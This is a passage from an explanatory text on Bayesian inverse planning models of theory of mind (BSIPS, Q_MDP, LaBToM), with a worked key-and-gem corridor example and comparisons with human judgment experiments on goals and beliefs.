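An observer could avoid these mistakes by using the exact costs, but they are hard to compute. Chattopadhayay and Halder note in their review that solving a POMDP exactly is PSPACE-hard when the number of steps is limited, so no one knows an efficient method that works in general. Without a limit on the steps, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case. These results concern the hardest problems, and the corridor is small enough to solve by hand. The difficulty grows because the planner has to consider every belief the player might reach as well as every state.

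*Point-based* solvers, such as point-based value iteration and SARSOP, cut this down by calculating values for a representative sample of the beliefs that the player could reach. POMCP instead simulates many possible futures from the current belief, choosing which to explore as it goes. Both approaches can account for the effort that reading the sign saves later, because they track how the belief changes after each observation. An observer would have to repeat this planning many times, since each possible goal gives the player a different planning problem and the hypotheses include many beliefs for each goal.

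The observer can also delay using Q_MDP. Tan and Xu (2026), in *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters*, study a planner that follows the player's changing belief exactly for a fixed number of steps, then uses Q_MDP to estimate the remaining cost. With zero steps, this is ordinary Q_MDP, and each extra step shrinks the bias by at least a fixed proportion.

Applying their scheme to the 50–50 player in the corridor shows how quickly this can work:

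| Steps of lookahead | Read the sign | Step left or right | Probability of reading at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 7 | 8 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 7 | 8.5 | 0.69 |

One step is enough to break the tie, because the calculation now takes into account that the player knows where to go after reading the sign but is still unsure after stepping left. Two steps reach the box and recover the exact costs. The corridor is a favourable case. Tan and Xu prove their general result for problems in which rewards count for less the later they arrive, but all moves in the corridor count equally, so the proof does not guarantee the same rate of improvement in similar puzzles.

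The planner estimates the lookahead costs from random simulations, so with a fixed number of simulations, looking further ahead also makes the estimates noisier. The error bound therefore falls at first and then rises as the search gets deeper. An observer who enumerates every possibility would avoid this noise but would have more branches to evaluate.

Tan and Xu also show that Q_MDP is exact for the part of the value that is linear in the belief, which is an average of what the player could achieve in each state. For a player who wants the free gem, this part is the whole value, because the best route is the same wherever the key is. The error comes from the remaining part, which depends on whether the player's uncertainty affects what it should do.

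Q_MDP gives the right probability of reading the sign for players who don't need the information, but too low a probability for players who do. Rescaling the weights doesn't remove this error, because the probability isn't underestimated by the same proportion under every hypothesis. When a player reads the sign, the observer therefore gives too little weight to the explanation that the player was unsure and wanted to find out.

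## Reweighting the hypotheses after each action and observation

After predicting the player's next action under every hypothesis, the observer watches what the player does and multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of that action under that hypothesis. If the action reveals something new to the observer, such as what is inside a box, the observer also multiplies each weight by the probability of seeing it under that hypothesis.

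### The posterior over whole histories

The player's belief can change along the way, so a full explanation of a walk has to include every belief the player held and every state the world was in. Ying and colleagues therefore infer the goal *g* together with a *belief history* $b_{0:T}$ and a *state history* $s_{0:T}$, which run from the start to the latest step *T*. If $a_t$ is the action at step *t* and $o_t$ is what the observer sees after it, the posterior is

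$$P(g, b_{0:T}, s_{0:T} \mid a_{1:T}, o_{0:T}) \;\propto\; P(g)\,P(s_0)\,P(b_0 \mid s_0)\,P(o_0 \mid s_0) \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid b_{t-1}, g)\; P(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_t)\; P(b_t \mid b_{t-1}, a_t, s_t)\; P(o_t \mid s_t)$$

The factors in front of the product are the priors over the goal, the starting state and the player's starting belief, and the probability of the observer's first view given that state. For each step of the walk, the product has four factors, which give the probability that a player with this goal and belief would take the action, that the action would produce the new state, that the player would then hold the new belief, and that the observer would see what it saw.

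The observer's view enters the formula as $o_t$, while the player's view enters only through the player's belief. In the box puzzles, both can see into an opened box. In the food-truck scenes, the observer can see the whole campus from above, but the student can't see around the building.

### The loop

BSIPS computes this product one step at a time. When a new action arrives, it does the following for each hypothesis:

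1. Apply the action to the old state to get the new state.
2. Update the player's belief by deleting the states that conflict with what the player now sees.
3. Compute the average cost of each action that was open to the player, using the belief the player held before it acted.
4. Multiply the weight by the Boltzmann probability of the action the player took.
5. Multiply the weight by the probability of the observer's new view in the new state.

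Step 3 must use the player's belief from before the action, because the player chose the action before seeing the result. Suppose a player opens box L, finds it empty, and now believes the key is in R. An observer who predicted the action from this new belief would treat the player as having known that L was empty, and would lower the weight of every hypothesis in which the player expected to find the key there.

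In the corridor, the probability in step 5 is always 1 or 0. A move along the corridor shows the observer nothing new, so step 5 doesn't change the weights. Opening a box eliminates every hypothesis in which the box held something else.

### Why the result is exact

The formula sums over every possible history, and even a short walk could have a great many. Once the observer has seen the actions, however, each hypothesis's starting state and belief can lead to only one history. The factors for the new state and the new belief equal 1 for that history and 0 for every other, so the sum has one nonzero term per hypothesis, and the loop computes all of these terms.

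Ying and colleagues point out that if actions had random results, the same procedure would be a *sequential Monte Carlo* method, which relies on random samples. Suppose a key jammed in its lock half the time and the observer couldn't see whether it had turned. Each hypothesis would split in two at every attempt, and the observer would have to follow both branches or pick one at random. Randomness in what the player perceives can cause the same problem. In Baker and colleagues' 2011 food-truck model, the student sometimes fails to notice a truck in plain view, so two students who start with the same belief and walk the same path can end up with different beliefs.

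Randomness in the player's planning is harder to handle. In the original SIPS of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the player searches for a plan, stops after a random amount of effort, and follows whatever partial plan it has found. The observer would have to sum over every plan the player might have made, which is intractable, so SIPS samples plans instead. BSIPS avoids this by assigning a fixed probability to each of the player's actions instead of assuming a hidden plan.

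"Exact" describes only the arithmetic. The result can still be wrong if the right explanation isn't among the hypotheses, or if Q_MDP gives an action the wrong value.

### Adding up the weights

Each weight belongs to a complete hypothesis, but the observer usually wants to know only part of it, such as which gem the player wants. To find the probability that the player wants a particular gem, the observer adds up the weights of all the hypotheses with that gem as the goal and divides by the total weight.

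The observer can use the same sum for anything the hypotheses specify. To judge whether the player holds a belief now, it adds up the weights of the hypotheses in which the player does. To judge whether the player held a belief at an earlier step, it adds up the present weights of the hypotheses in which the player held it then, so the result also reflects everything the player has done since.

An observer can also use sums like these to infer the state of the world. In the second experiment of Baker and colleagues, the observer couldn't see where three food carts were parked, but knew that the agent liked Afghani food best, then Burmese, then Colombian. The Afghani and Burmese carts could each be closed. In one scene, the agent could see the north spot from the start, went to look at the west spot, and returned to eat at the north one without checking the east. Both the model and the participants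 concluded that the Burmese cart was in the north, the Afghani cart in the west and the Colombian cart in the east, because the agent would stop searching if he found his favourite cart closed. The model reached this answer by summing probabilities over the agent's possible starting beliefs and over which carts were open.

### The corridor in numbers

The corridor example uses 12 hypotheses, each with the same prior. They combine two goals (the free gem or the locked gem), two key locations (box L or box R) and three initial beliefs (the player is 90%, 50% or 10% sure that the key is in L). These three beliefs replace the four on the three-particle grid. The 50% belief represents a player with no opinion, and all three give each box some probability, so a player who finds one box empty still has a possible state left. We set β to 1.

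The player steps left twice, opens box L, finds it empty and turns right. To predict these actions, the observer needs the average cost of everything the player could have done instead:

| Goal and starting belief | At 0: left / right | At −1: left / right | At −2: open / left / right | L empty: left / right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked gem, 90% L | 6.2 / 7.8 | 5.4 / 7 | 4.5 / 6.4 / 6.2 | 10 / 8 |
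| Locked gem, 50% L | 7 / 7 | 7 / 7 | 6.5 / 8 / 7 | 10 / 8 |
| Locked gem, 10% L | 7.8 / 6.2 | 8.6 / 7 | 8.5 / 9.6 / 7.8 | 10 / 8 |
| Free gem, any belief | 4 / 6 | 3 / 5 | 3 / 2 / 4 | 2 / 4 |

Take the 4.5 in the top row. If the key is in L, opening the box and fetching the locked gem takes 4 actions. If the key is in R, the player wastes an action on L and then needs 8 more, for a total of 9. A player who is 90% sure of L expects 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 9 = 4.5. The Boltzmann policy then gives the probability that this player opens the box:

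$$\frac{e^{-4.5}}{e^{-4.5} + e^{-6.4} + e^{-6.2}} = 0.751$$

The same calculation for the other rows and steps gives the probability of each action the player took:

| Goal and starting belief | Left | Left | Open L | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked gem, 90% L | 0.832 | 0.832 | 0.751 | 0.881 |
| Locked gem, 50% L | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.547 | 0.881 |
| Locked gem, 10% L | 0.168 | 0.168 | 0.299 | 0.881 |
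| Free gem, any belief | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.245 | 0.119 |

Multiplying along each row gives the weights. Every hypothesis starts with a weight of 1, because equal priors cancel when the observer rescales the weights. The next table covers the six hypotheses in which the key is in R. Each has a matching hypothesis with the key in L. The matching hypothesis has the same weight until the player opens the box and a weight of zero afterwards.

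| Goal and starting belief | Start | Left | Left | Open L, empty | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked gem, 90% L | 1 | 0.832 | 0.692 | 0.520 | 0.458 |
| Locked gem, 50% L | 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| Locked gem, 10% L | 1 | 0.168 | 0.028 | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| Locked gem, sum | 3 | 1.500 | 0.970 | 0.665 | 0.585 |
| Free gem, each of three beliefs | 1 | 0.881 | 0.776 | 0.190 | 0.023 |
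| Free gem, sum | 3 | 2.642 | 2.327 | 0.570 | 0.068 |
| **Probability of the locked gem** | **0.50** | **0.36** | **0.29** | **0.54** | **0.90** |

The last row is the locked-gem sum divided by the total. After the first step, for example, it is 1.500 / (1.500 + 2.642) = 0.36.

The two steps left are evidence that the player wants the free gem, because a player who wants it should always go left, while one who wants the locked gem might go either way, depending on where it thinks the key is. When the player opens the box, the observer now favours the locked gem instead, because a player going for the free gem would have no use for a key.

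Finding the box empty doesn't change either gem's probability of being the goal. Until then, the key was equally likely to be in either box under every combination of goal and belief, so the observation removes half the weight of each combination. But the observer does learn that a player who was confident of L was wrong. The probability that the player started out 90% sure of the wrong box doubles, from 0.29 before the observer sees inside the box to 0.57 after.

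The player then turns right, away from the free gem and towards the other box. A player who wants the locked gem is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to do this as one who wants the free gem, so the probability that the player wants the locked gem rises from 0.54 to 0.90. The most probable hypothesis is now that the player wants the locked gem and began 90% sure of the wrong box. Its probability is 0.458 / (0.585 + 0.068) = 0.70.

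Adding logarithms is often easier than multiplying probabilities when comparing two hypotheses, because a long product soon becomes extremely small. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025), which adapts inverse planning to larger problems, splits the comparison into the evidence from earlier steps and the evidence from the latest action and belief update. For example, suppose two players both start 90% sure of L but want different gems. Each step left shifts the log ratio by −0.06, slightly towards the free gem. Opening the box adds 1.12, which brings the total before the last step to 1.01 in favour of the locked gem. The turn adds 2.00, and the new total of 3.01 makes the locked-gem player about 20 times as probable as the other.

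### How a later action changes the estimate of an earlier belief

The observer can also track what it thinks the player believed at the start. Each figure below is the sum of the weights for both gems, divided by the total weight. Some columns don't add up to exactly 1 because of rounding.

| Starting belief | Start | Left | Left | Open L, empty | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% L | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
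| 50% L | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 10% L | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

In the last column, the probability that the player started out 90% sure of L rises from 0.57 to 0.74 when the player turns right. This is surprising at first, because the player has already seen the empty box and knows that the key is in R. So players who want the same gem are equally likely to turn right, whichever of the three beliefs they started with.

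The turn is evidence about the player's earlier belief because it is evidence about the goal. Most of the locked gem's weight is on the 90% belief, because a player who wanted that gem and doubted that the key was in L would probably not have walked there. The free gem's weight is spread evenly over the three beliefs, because a player who wanted it had no use for the key. So when the turn shifts probability to the locked gem, it also raises the probability that the player started with the 90% belief, even though the player had stopped holding that belief before turning.

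By joint inference, Baker and colleagues mean that beliefs and desires are *coupled* in the observer's posterior, so learning about one changes the estimate of the other. Their program considers every combination at once, but they don't claim that people do. An observer could start with no view about the agent's belief, infer its desires from the whole path, and then use those desires to infer its initial belief. In the corridor, this gives the same answer if the observer keeps its uncertainty at each stage. The probability that the agent wants the locked gem is 0.90, and the probability of the 90% belief given that desire is 0.78. Their product is 0.70, as before.

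The 2011 food-truck experiment already involved looking back like this. Baker and colleagues showed participants the path the student took, then asked what he had thought was in the hidden parking spot before he set off. They compare the model's calculation to the *forward-backward algorithm*, a standard method that goes through a sequence once in each direction to revise estimates of earlier hidden states using later evidence. BSIPS needs no backward pass because each hypothesis keeps its starting belief and always has an up-to-date weight.

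### The same walk without false beliefs

The true-belief model has only four hypotheses for the corridor, because the player always knows where the key is. With the same costs and β, the same walk leads to the opposite conclusion about the goal:

| Probability of the locked gem | Start | Left | Left | Open L | See it is empty | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player may be wrong or unsure | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
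| Player always knows | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

The models roughly agree until the observer sees inside the box. Under the true-belief model, a player who opens L probably wants the locked gem and knows the key is there. The empty box rules that explanation out and leaves only the two hypotheses with the key in R. Their weights at the end are:

- Locked gem: 0.119 × 0.119 × 0.245 × 0.881 = 0.0031
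- Free gem: 0.881 × 0.881 × 0.245 × 0.119 = 0.0226

The locked gem's probability is 0.0031 / (0.0031 + 0.0226), or about 0.12. A player who wanted either gem would have wasted an action opening a box they knew was empty, so that action doesn't favor either hypothesis. A player who wanted the locked gem would also have taken two steps in the wrong direction at the beginning, while one who wanted the free gem would have taken only one, at the end. The free gem is more probable because it requires one fewer mistake.

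A higher β widens the disagreement because it makes wrong turns less probable, so the true-belief observer becomes more confident in the wrong goal. At β = 2.83, the value that best fits human judgments, the longer list gives the locked gem a probability above 0.999 and the true-belief model gives it 0.003.

Assuming that the player has no false beliefs can therefore reverse the inferred goal, which is a problem even if the observer only wants to know the goal. The assumption did no harm in the earlier box experiment of Ying and colleagues, where the player knew what was in the boxes. In the food-truck scenes, however, Baker and colleagues found that a true-belief version of their model matched people's judgments of what the student wanted less well than the full model did, with a correlation of 0.72 instead of 0.91. Its estimates of what he believed did not correlate with people's judgments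 at all.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, warn about the same mistake in systems that infer people's preferences from their choices. Such systems usually treat any departure from the best choice as random noise. But a false belief leads to the same wrong choice repeatedly, so the system may infer that the person doesn't want the thing they keep missing. In one of their examples, someone takes a long route to a vegetarian café and passes a noodle shop that is closed. In their model, if the person was confident the shop was open, the best explanation for the route is that they like noodles a lot. If the person thought it was closed, the route is not evidence of whether they like noodles.

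An observer that keeps both lists can test which assumption fits the player better by comparing the average weight of the hypotheses on each. Before the observer sees inside the box, the true-belief list has a slightly higher average because it puts none of its prior on players who are unsure or mistaken. By the end of the walk, the whole sequence is 8.5 times as probable under the longer list, which allows false beliefs. The observer needs that list for the comparison, but it doesn't need to know in advance that the player was wrong.

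## Turning the result into statements about what the agent believes

After each action, BSIPS has a long list of weighted hypotheses, whereas people describe the player in a sentence, such as "she wrongly thinks the key is in box 1". Ying and colleagues connect such sentences to the hypotheses with a formal language for sentences about belief, the *epistemic language of thought*, and call the combined model LaBToM (language-augmented Bayesian theory of mind). A language model translates the English sentence into a formula, and the observer adds up the weights of the hypotheses under which the formula is true.

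### What counts as believing

Take the sentence "The player believes that the red key is in box 1 or box 2". The part after "that" becomes

$$\varphi = \exists K.\ \text{iscolor}(K, \text{red}) \wedge (\text{inside}(K, \text{box1}) \vee \text{inside}(K, \text{box2}))$$

or in words, "there is some K that is red and is inside box 1 or box 2". Each environment state is a set of facts, so φ is either true or false in it. A player who is unsure of the state gives φ the total probability of the states that make it true:

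$$\Pr(\text{player}, \varphi) = \sum_{s} b(s)\,[\varphi \text{ is true in } s]$$

*b(s)* is the probability the player assigns to state *s*, and the square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if not.

The wording of the sentence sets how high this probability has to be. "Believes" requires at least 0.75. Believing that something "might" be so requires only 0.20, and believing that it "must" be so requires 0.95. The three starting beliefs from the corridor example give these results:

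| Player's probability for box L | Thinks the key might be in L | Believes it is in L | Believes it must be in L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | true | true | false |
| 0.5 | true | false | false |
| 0.1 | false | false | false |

The 50% player doesn't believe that the key is in L and doesn't believe that it is in R, but does believe that it is in L or R, because the player gives that a probability of 1. The translation therefore has to distinguish "the player believes that the key is in L or R" from "the player believes that the key is in L, or believes that it is in R".

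Philosophers call the idea behind these thresholds the *Lockean thesis*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* defines it as the proposal that people should believe a proposition if and only if their degree of belief in it is above a threshold. The philosopher Brian Weatherson describes the objection that, under this thesis, someone can believe A and believe B without believing "A and B". For example, a player might be 80% sure that the red key is in box 1 and, independently, 80% sure that the blue key is in box 2. Both pass the threshold of 0.75, but the player gives the two together a probability of only 0.64.

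Philosophers also disagree about how high the threshold should be. John Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre argue in *Belief is weak* (2016) that believing something only requires thinking it likely. A player who gives box 1 a probability of 2/3 would then believe that the key is there, though 2/3 is below 0.75. *Strong belief is ordinary* replies that even if the English word "belief" is this weak, the stronger notion that philosophers use may still be part of everyday thought.

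The coarse grid of beliefs removes most of these differences. Three particles allow no probability between 0.75 and 0.95, so a player who "believes" something is always certain of it, and "believes" and "must" apply to the same players. Weatherson's case can't arise either, because a player who is certain of each of two things is also certain that both are true. Any threshold for "believes" above 2/3 would give the same results, but lowering it to 0.6 would add all the players who are two-thirds sure.

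### The observer's uncertainty and the player's

The observer finds the probability of a sentence ψ about the player with the same sum of weights that it uses for goals. If $w_h$ is the weight of hypothesis *h*, this is

$$P(\psi \mid \text{evidence}) = \frac{\sum_h w_h\,[\psi \text{ is true in } h]}{\sum_h w_h}$$

This separates the player's uncertainty about where the key is from the observer's uncertainty about what the player thinks. Suppose one observer believes the player is certain of one box, with even odds on whether that box is L or R. A second observer is sure that the player considers the boxes equally likely.

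| | Believes the key is in L | Thinks it might be in L |
|---|---|---|
| First observer | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second observer | 0 | 1 |

In both cases, the player's probability for L averages 0.5, so an observer who kept only the average could not tell the two cases apart.

A false belief adds a condition on the state. "The player wrongly believes that φ" becomes believes(player, φ) ∧ ¬φ, where ¬ means "not", and its probability is

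$$\frac{\sum_h w_h\,[\Pr_h(\text{player}, \varphi) \ge 0.75]\;[\varphi \text{ is false in } s_h]}{\sum_h w_h}$$

where $s_h$ is the environment state in hypothesis *h*. In the corridor, after the player's two steps left, the observer gives a probability of 0.45 to "the player believes the key is in L". The key is in R in half of those hypotheses by weight, so "the player wrongly believes the key is in L" has a probability of 0.22.

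A sentence's probability also depends on the time it refers to. When the player opens L and finds it empty, the probability of "wrongly believes" drops to zero, while the probability of "wrongly believed at the start" rises.

### Even odds for each sentence

With equal weight on every hypothesis, a vague sentence has an advantage because more hypotheses make it true. Two of the three starting beliefs in the corridor make "the player thinks the key might be in R" true, but only one makes "the player believes the key is in L" true. The first sentence therefore starts at 0.67 and the second at 0.33. A single step left is evidence against the first and for the second, but it isn't enough to reverse their order:

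| | Equal weights, start | Equal weights, after one step left | Even odds, start | Even odds, after one step left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the key is in L | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Thinks it might be in R | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The last two columns use the alternative that Ying and colleagues tested in 2024, which gives each sentence a prior probability of 0.5 however many hypotheses make it true. The score is then

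$$\bar{L}(\psi) = \frac{P(\text{actions} \mid \psi)}{P(\text{actions} \mid \psi) + P(\text{actions} \mid \neg\psi)}$$

This value compares how well the sentence and its negation predict the actions. It is above 0.5 if the actions are evidence for the sentence, below 0.5 if they are evidence against it, and exactly 0.5 if they are neither.

People's ratings of belief sentences were closer to this score than to the one with equal weights. In the 2024 experiment, where the player knew what was in the boxes, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.86. When Ying and colleagues allowed the player to be wrong or unsure, they were 0.81 and 0.78 overall, and 0.80 and 0.71 for sentences about what the player believed at the start. The gap may be larger for these sentences because opening a box settles many questions about the player's current belief under either prior, while the observer can only infer the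 starting belief from the player's actions.

However, the scores for different sentences can't all be read as probabilities, because the scores of mutually exclusive sentences can add up to more than 1. Suppose the player knows which of three boxes holds the only key. Before the player moves, "believes it is in box 1", "believes it is in box 2" and "believes it is in box 3" each score 0.5, for a total of 1.5, though only one can be true.

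A sentence can even score lower than a more specific one that implies it. Suppose the player walks to box 1, and this is ten times as likely if the key is there as if it is in either of the other boxes. "Believes it is in box 1" scores 1 / (1 + 0.1) = 0.91, while "Believes it is in box 1 or box 2" scores 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.1) = 0.85.

Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this way of rating is "not Bayesian in the orthodox sense". They suggest that people will say someone believes something only if there is evidence for that belief. The score is therefore a better model of how people rate sentences than of how likely those sentences are to be true. An observer who had to bet on the player's belief should use a prior over hypotheses.

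### Knowledge as true belief

LaBToM defines knowledge as a belief that is true:

$$\text{knows}(\text{player}, \varphi) = \text{believes}(\text{player}, \varphi) \wedge \varphi$$

The formula for a false belief is the same except that φ has to be false. In the corridor, when the box turned out to be empty, the observer gave a probability of 0.57 to the player having started out wrongly believing that the key was in L. If the box had contained the key, the observer would have given the same 0.57 to the player having known where it was, because the player would have behaved the same way up to that point.

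People don't use "know" the way the model does. Its ratings of sentences about what the player knew at the start correlate with people's at only 0.31. Ying and colleagues attribute the disagreement to *justification*, the requirement that someone who knows a thing have a good reason to believe it. A player who has seen the key in a box has a good reason to believe it is there. At the start, the player has not looked in any box, so a correct belief about the contents may seem like a lucky guess.

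The model's uniform prior supports the participants' judgment, because under that prior a starting belief can be correct only by luck. To represent a player with good reason for a correct belief, the observer would need either a prior in which starting beliefs tend to match the state or a record of how the player formed those beliefs.

*The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026) proposes a model that derives an agent's beliefs from a record of what information the agent had access to, in what order, and how credible each source was. An observer with this record could distinguish a player who had watched someone hide the key from one who had guessed. The paper also objects that Bayesian models generally take beliefs as inputs. This is only partly true of BSIPS, which infers the starting belief from actions but does not model how the agent formed it.

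Requiring the player to have seen the key would probably be too strict. If the player walks straight past two boxes and opens the one with the key, an onlooker may reasonably suspect that someone told them where it was, even without seeing it happen.

### Which true sentences people choose

People would mention only a few of the many true statements they could make about a person's beliefs. If a friend is emptying her fruit basket to find her lost keys, you might say that she thinks they could be in the basket, but you probably wouldn't say that she believes she owns a fruit basket.

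Ying and colleagues studied this choice in 2025 with 41 participants, who watched a player look for keys to reach a treasure chest. The observer in their model was given the player's goal and had to infer only the player's beliefs. The experiment had 18 scenarios, though the paper also gives the number as 21. After each scenario, participants ranked three sentences about the player's beliefs by how likely they would be to use them. The researchers made all three plausible because they expected people to reject false ones anyway.

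They compared the rankings with three measures. *Accuracy* is the probability that the sentence is true, assuming even prior odds. *Informativity* is how much the sentence would change the views of a listener who can see the map but hasn't inferred anything from the player's actions. Since the sentence only rules out hypotheses, this equals −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the listener gave the sentence beforehand. With one key in one of three boxes, 6 of the 10 beliefs on the grid make "thinks it might be in box 1" true, so its informativity is 0.5. Only 1 of the 10 makes "believes it is in box 1" true, so its informativity is 2.3.

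*Causal relevance* measures how much the belief mattered to what the player did. The observer intervenes in its model of the player, setting the belief to true or false while leaving the past unchanged, and predicts the player's actions again. The intervention takes place when the player's beliefs last changed, usually on opening a box, and the measure covers only the actions since then. It has three parts:

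- Necessity: the probability that the player would have acted differently if the sentence had been false.
- Sufficiency: the probability that the player would have acted in the same way if it had been true.
- Normality, *N*: the probability of the sentence given only what happened before that point.

Ying and colleagues combine them as

$$\text{Causal} = [(1 - N) \times \text{necessity}]^{\alpha_1} \times [N \times \text{sufficiency}]^{\alpha_2}$$

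where $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ control how much each half counts. A belief that the player was bound to have gets a score of zero because *N* is 1. If a player has just seen that box 2 is empty and walks to box 1, "believes box 2 is empty" is true but does little to explain the walk.

In the corridor example, suppose the observer knows that the player wants the locked gem and sees the player step left twice and open L. The three starting beliefs are again equally probable, and β is 1.

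| Sentence about the start | *N* | Necessity | Sufficiency | Score with both exponents at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the key is in L | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Thinks it might be in L | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

The more specific belief scores higher because a player who holds it is much more likely to take exactly these actions. But the result depends on the exponents. With 1.6 and 10, the values that best fit the participants' rankings, the vaguer sentence scores higher because the second half of the formula dominates and favours beliefs that were common to begin with.

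The correlations with people's average rankings were:

| Measure | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.36 |
| Informativity | 0.43 |
| Accuracy and informativity | 0.68 |
| Causal relevance | 0.81 |
| All three | 0.82 |

Causal relevance predicted the rankings best of the three, and adding the others barely helped. The study left out implausible sentences, so the remaining ones differed little in accuracy, and the low figure for accuracy doesn't mean that people are indifferent to the truth. The researchers chose the exponents to maximise the correlations they report, and the exponent of 10 was the highest they tried.

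Causal relevance is also hard to separate from the other two measures in these scenarios. Its rankings correlated at 0.81 with those from accuracy and informativity combined, perhaps because a belief that explains an action is usually also likely and worth mentioning. The combination did worse when the choice was between a safe but vague sentence and a riskier, more specific one. The combination's correlation with people's rankings also fell from 0.68 to 0.54 if the listener couldn't see the map.

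In one scenario, neither approach matched people's rankings. The player went to box 3 although box 2 was closer. The causal model gave a low score to the sentence saying that the player believed a red key was in box 2 or box 3, because a rational player who believed this would have checked the closer box first. Ying and colleagues suggest that participants may have allowed for a less efficient search order. Participants may also have read the sentence as "the player thinks it is in box 2, or thinks it is in box 3", which is true of a player who is sure the key is in box 3 and walks straight there.

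## How well the inferences match human judgments

Researchers test these models by showing people the same scenes and comparing their answers with the models'. They usually report the correlation, *r*, between a model's scores and the average human ratings. It is 1 if the ratings rise in a straight line with the scores, and 0 if there is no linear relationship. The first experiments asked people only about goals, and later ones also asked about beliefs.

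### Goals in a maze

In 2009, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of a dot, described as an intelligent alien, moving through a maze with three marked goals. A wall blocked the way, but in some mazes it had a gap the alien could pass through. Each of the 99 animations stopped before the alien reached a goal. Participants chose the most likely goal and rated how likely the other two were relative to it. In a second experiment, 16 people saw the longest version of each path and rated how likely the alien was to have had each goal in mind at an earlier point.

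The researchers compared three inverse planning models with a rule of thumb that used only the alien's last move:

| Model | Goal at the point where the animation stops | Goal at an earlier point |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Goal can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Fixed goal with a possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The rule of thumb involves no inference from the earlier path, yet its correlation with human judgments was 0.96. All four models make similar predictions for most of these animations, so a high overall correlation is little help in determining which model is right.

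The models' predictions differ on a small set of paths. In some of these, the alien walks around the wall although it could have used the gap, and its next moves fit A and B equally well. Participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, presumably because an alien heading for B would have taken the shortcut. The rule of thumb gave A and B about equal ratings. Inverse planning models reproduced the preference for A because they use the whole path. This result is better evidence for them than the 0.97 correlation.

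The two models with fixed goals did badly in the second experiment because their inferences had to be the same for every point on a path, while people's answers changed. The best model also needed a different probability of a goal change at each step, 0.25 in the first experiment and 0.65 in the second, although the mazes were the same. Baker and colleagues suggest that looking back over a path may have encouraged people to infer changes of mind. They used cross-validation to guard against overfitting, but someone applying the model to a new task would still have to guess this probability.

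### Desires and beliefs at the food trucks

In the 2011 food-truck experiment by Baker and colleagues, seventeen people watched the student walk around campus, then rated how much he liked each truck. They also rated how strongly he had believed, before setting off, that the hidden spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. The scenes differed in his starting point, the shape of the building and whether there was a second truck.

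The researchers left out one participant who had misunderstood the instructions. They also left out the 24 of 78 scenes that stopped when the student first saw the hidden spot, because many participants said afterwards that these had confused them. The correlations for the rest were:

| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Student knows where every truck is | 0.67 | 0.11 |
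| Student never revises his belief | 0.61 | 0.39 |

The 0.11 shows that people weren't simply reporting where the trucks were when they rated the student's beliefs. The model in which the student never revises his belief also poorly explains why he looks behind the building and turns back, because it has to give him a very implausible starting belief to account for the turn.

The full model fits beliefs less well than desires. It accounts for 81% of the variation in people's average ratings of desires and 58% for beliefs (the squared correlations). Baker and colleagues suggest that beliefs are harder to infer from actions. When someone reaches for a glass, the movement is evidence of what she wants, but no movement is such direct evidence of what she thinks is in it. Likewise, in the corridor, a player who wants the free gem walks left whatever it believes about the boxes.

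Most of the biggest differences between the model and people come from five of the original scenes, in which the student took the longer way round to check the hidden spot. No combination of belief and desire in the model could make that path sensible, but participants rated his mental states anyway. Part of the shortfall therefore comes from paths that a theory of rational action can't explain.

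The model used distance as people did. When the student walked a long way to a spot he couldn't see, both the model and people inferred that he strongly believed a better truck was there. When he went straight to a nearby truck, they inferred only that he probably liked it more than the others.

### Puzzles with a player who knows everything

The food-truck scenes need little planning beyond a choice of route. In the 2024 experiment by Ying and colleagues, the player had to collect keys to reach one of four gems and knew what was in every box. The researchers made 18 puzzles and recruited 100 participants, who each saw nine. At several points in each puzzle, participants ticked every gem the player might want. They also rated two sentences, such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1," on a seven-point scale.

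In one puzzle, the player picks up a red key. Only the circular gem requires a red key, so both people and the model infer that the player wants that gem. The player also needs a blue key to reach it but walks past box 1, so both then give a very low rating to the statement that the player believes box 1 contains a blue key. The inference about the belief depends on the inference about the goal, since a player with no use for a blue key would have walked past the box anyway.

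The model's inferences correlated with people's judgments at 0.93 for goals and 0.92 for sentences about beliefs. A rival model assumed that the player always tries to move physically closer to its gem. Its correlations were only 0.17 for goals and 0.04 for beliefs, because it couldn't explain why a player would walk away from a gem to fetch a key.

The score for belief inferences rose from 0.76 in the food-truck study to 0.92 here, but this isn't evidence of progress, because the player in the puzzles is always right about what is in the boxes. Participants could judge what the player believed by working out what the boxes contained, without having to distinguish belief from fact. Another rival model was given the contents of the boxes and reported them as the player's beliefs. It scored 0.64, while a similar shortcut scored only 0.11 with the food trucks, because the player's beliefs in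 the puzzles always match the facts.

### Players who can be wrong

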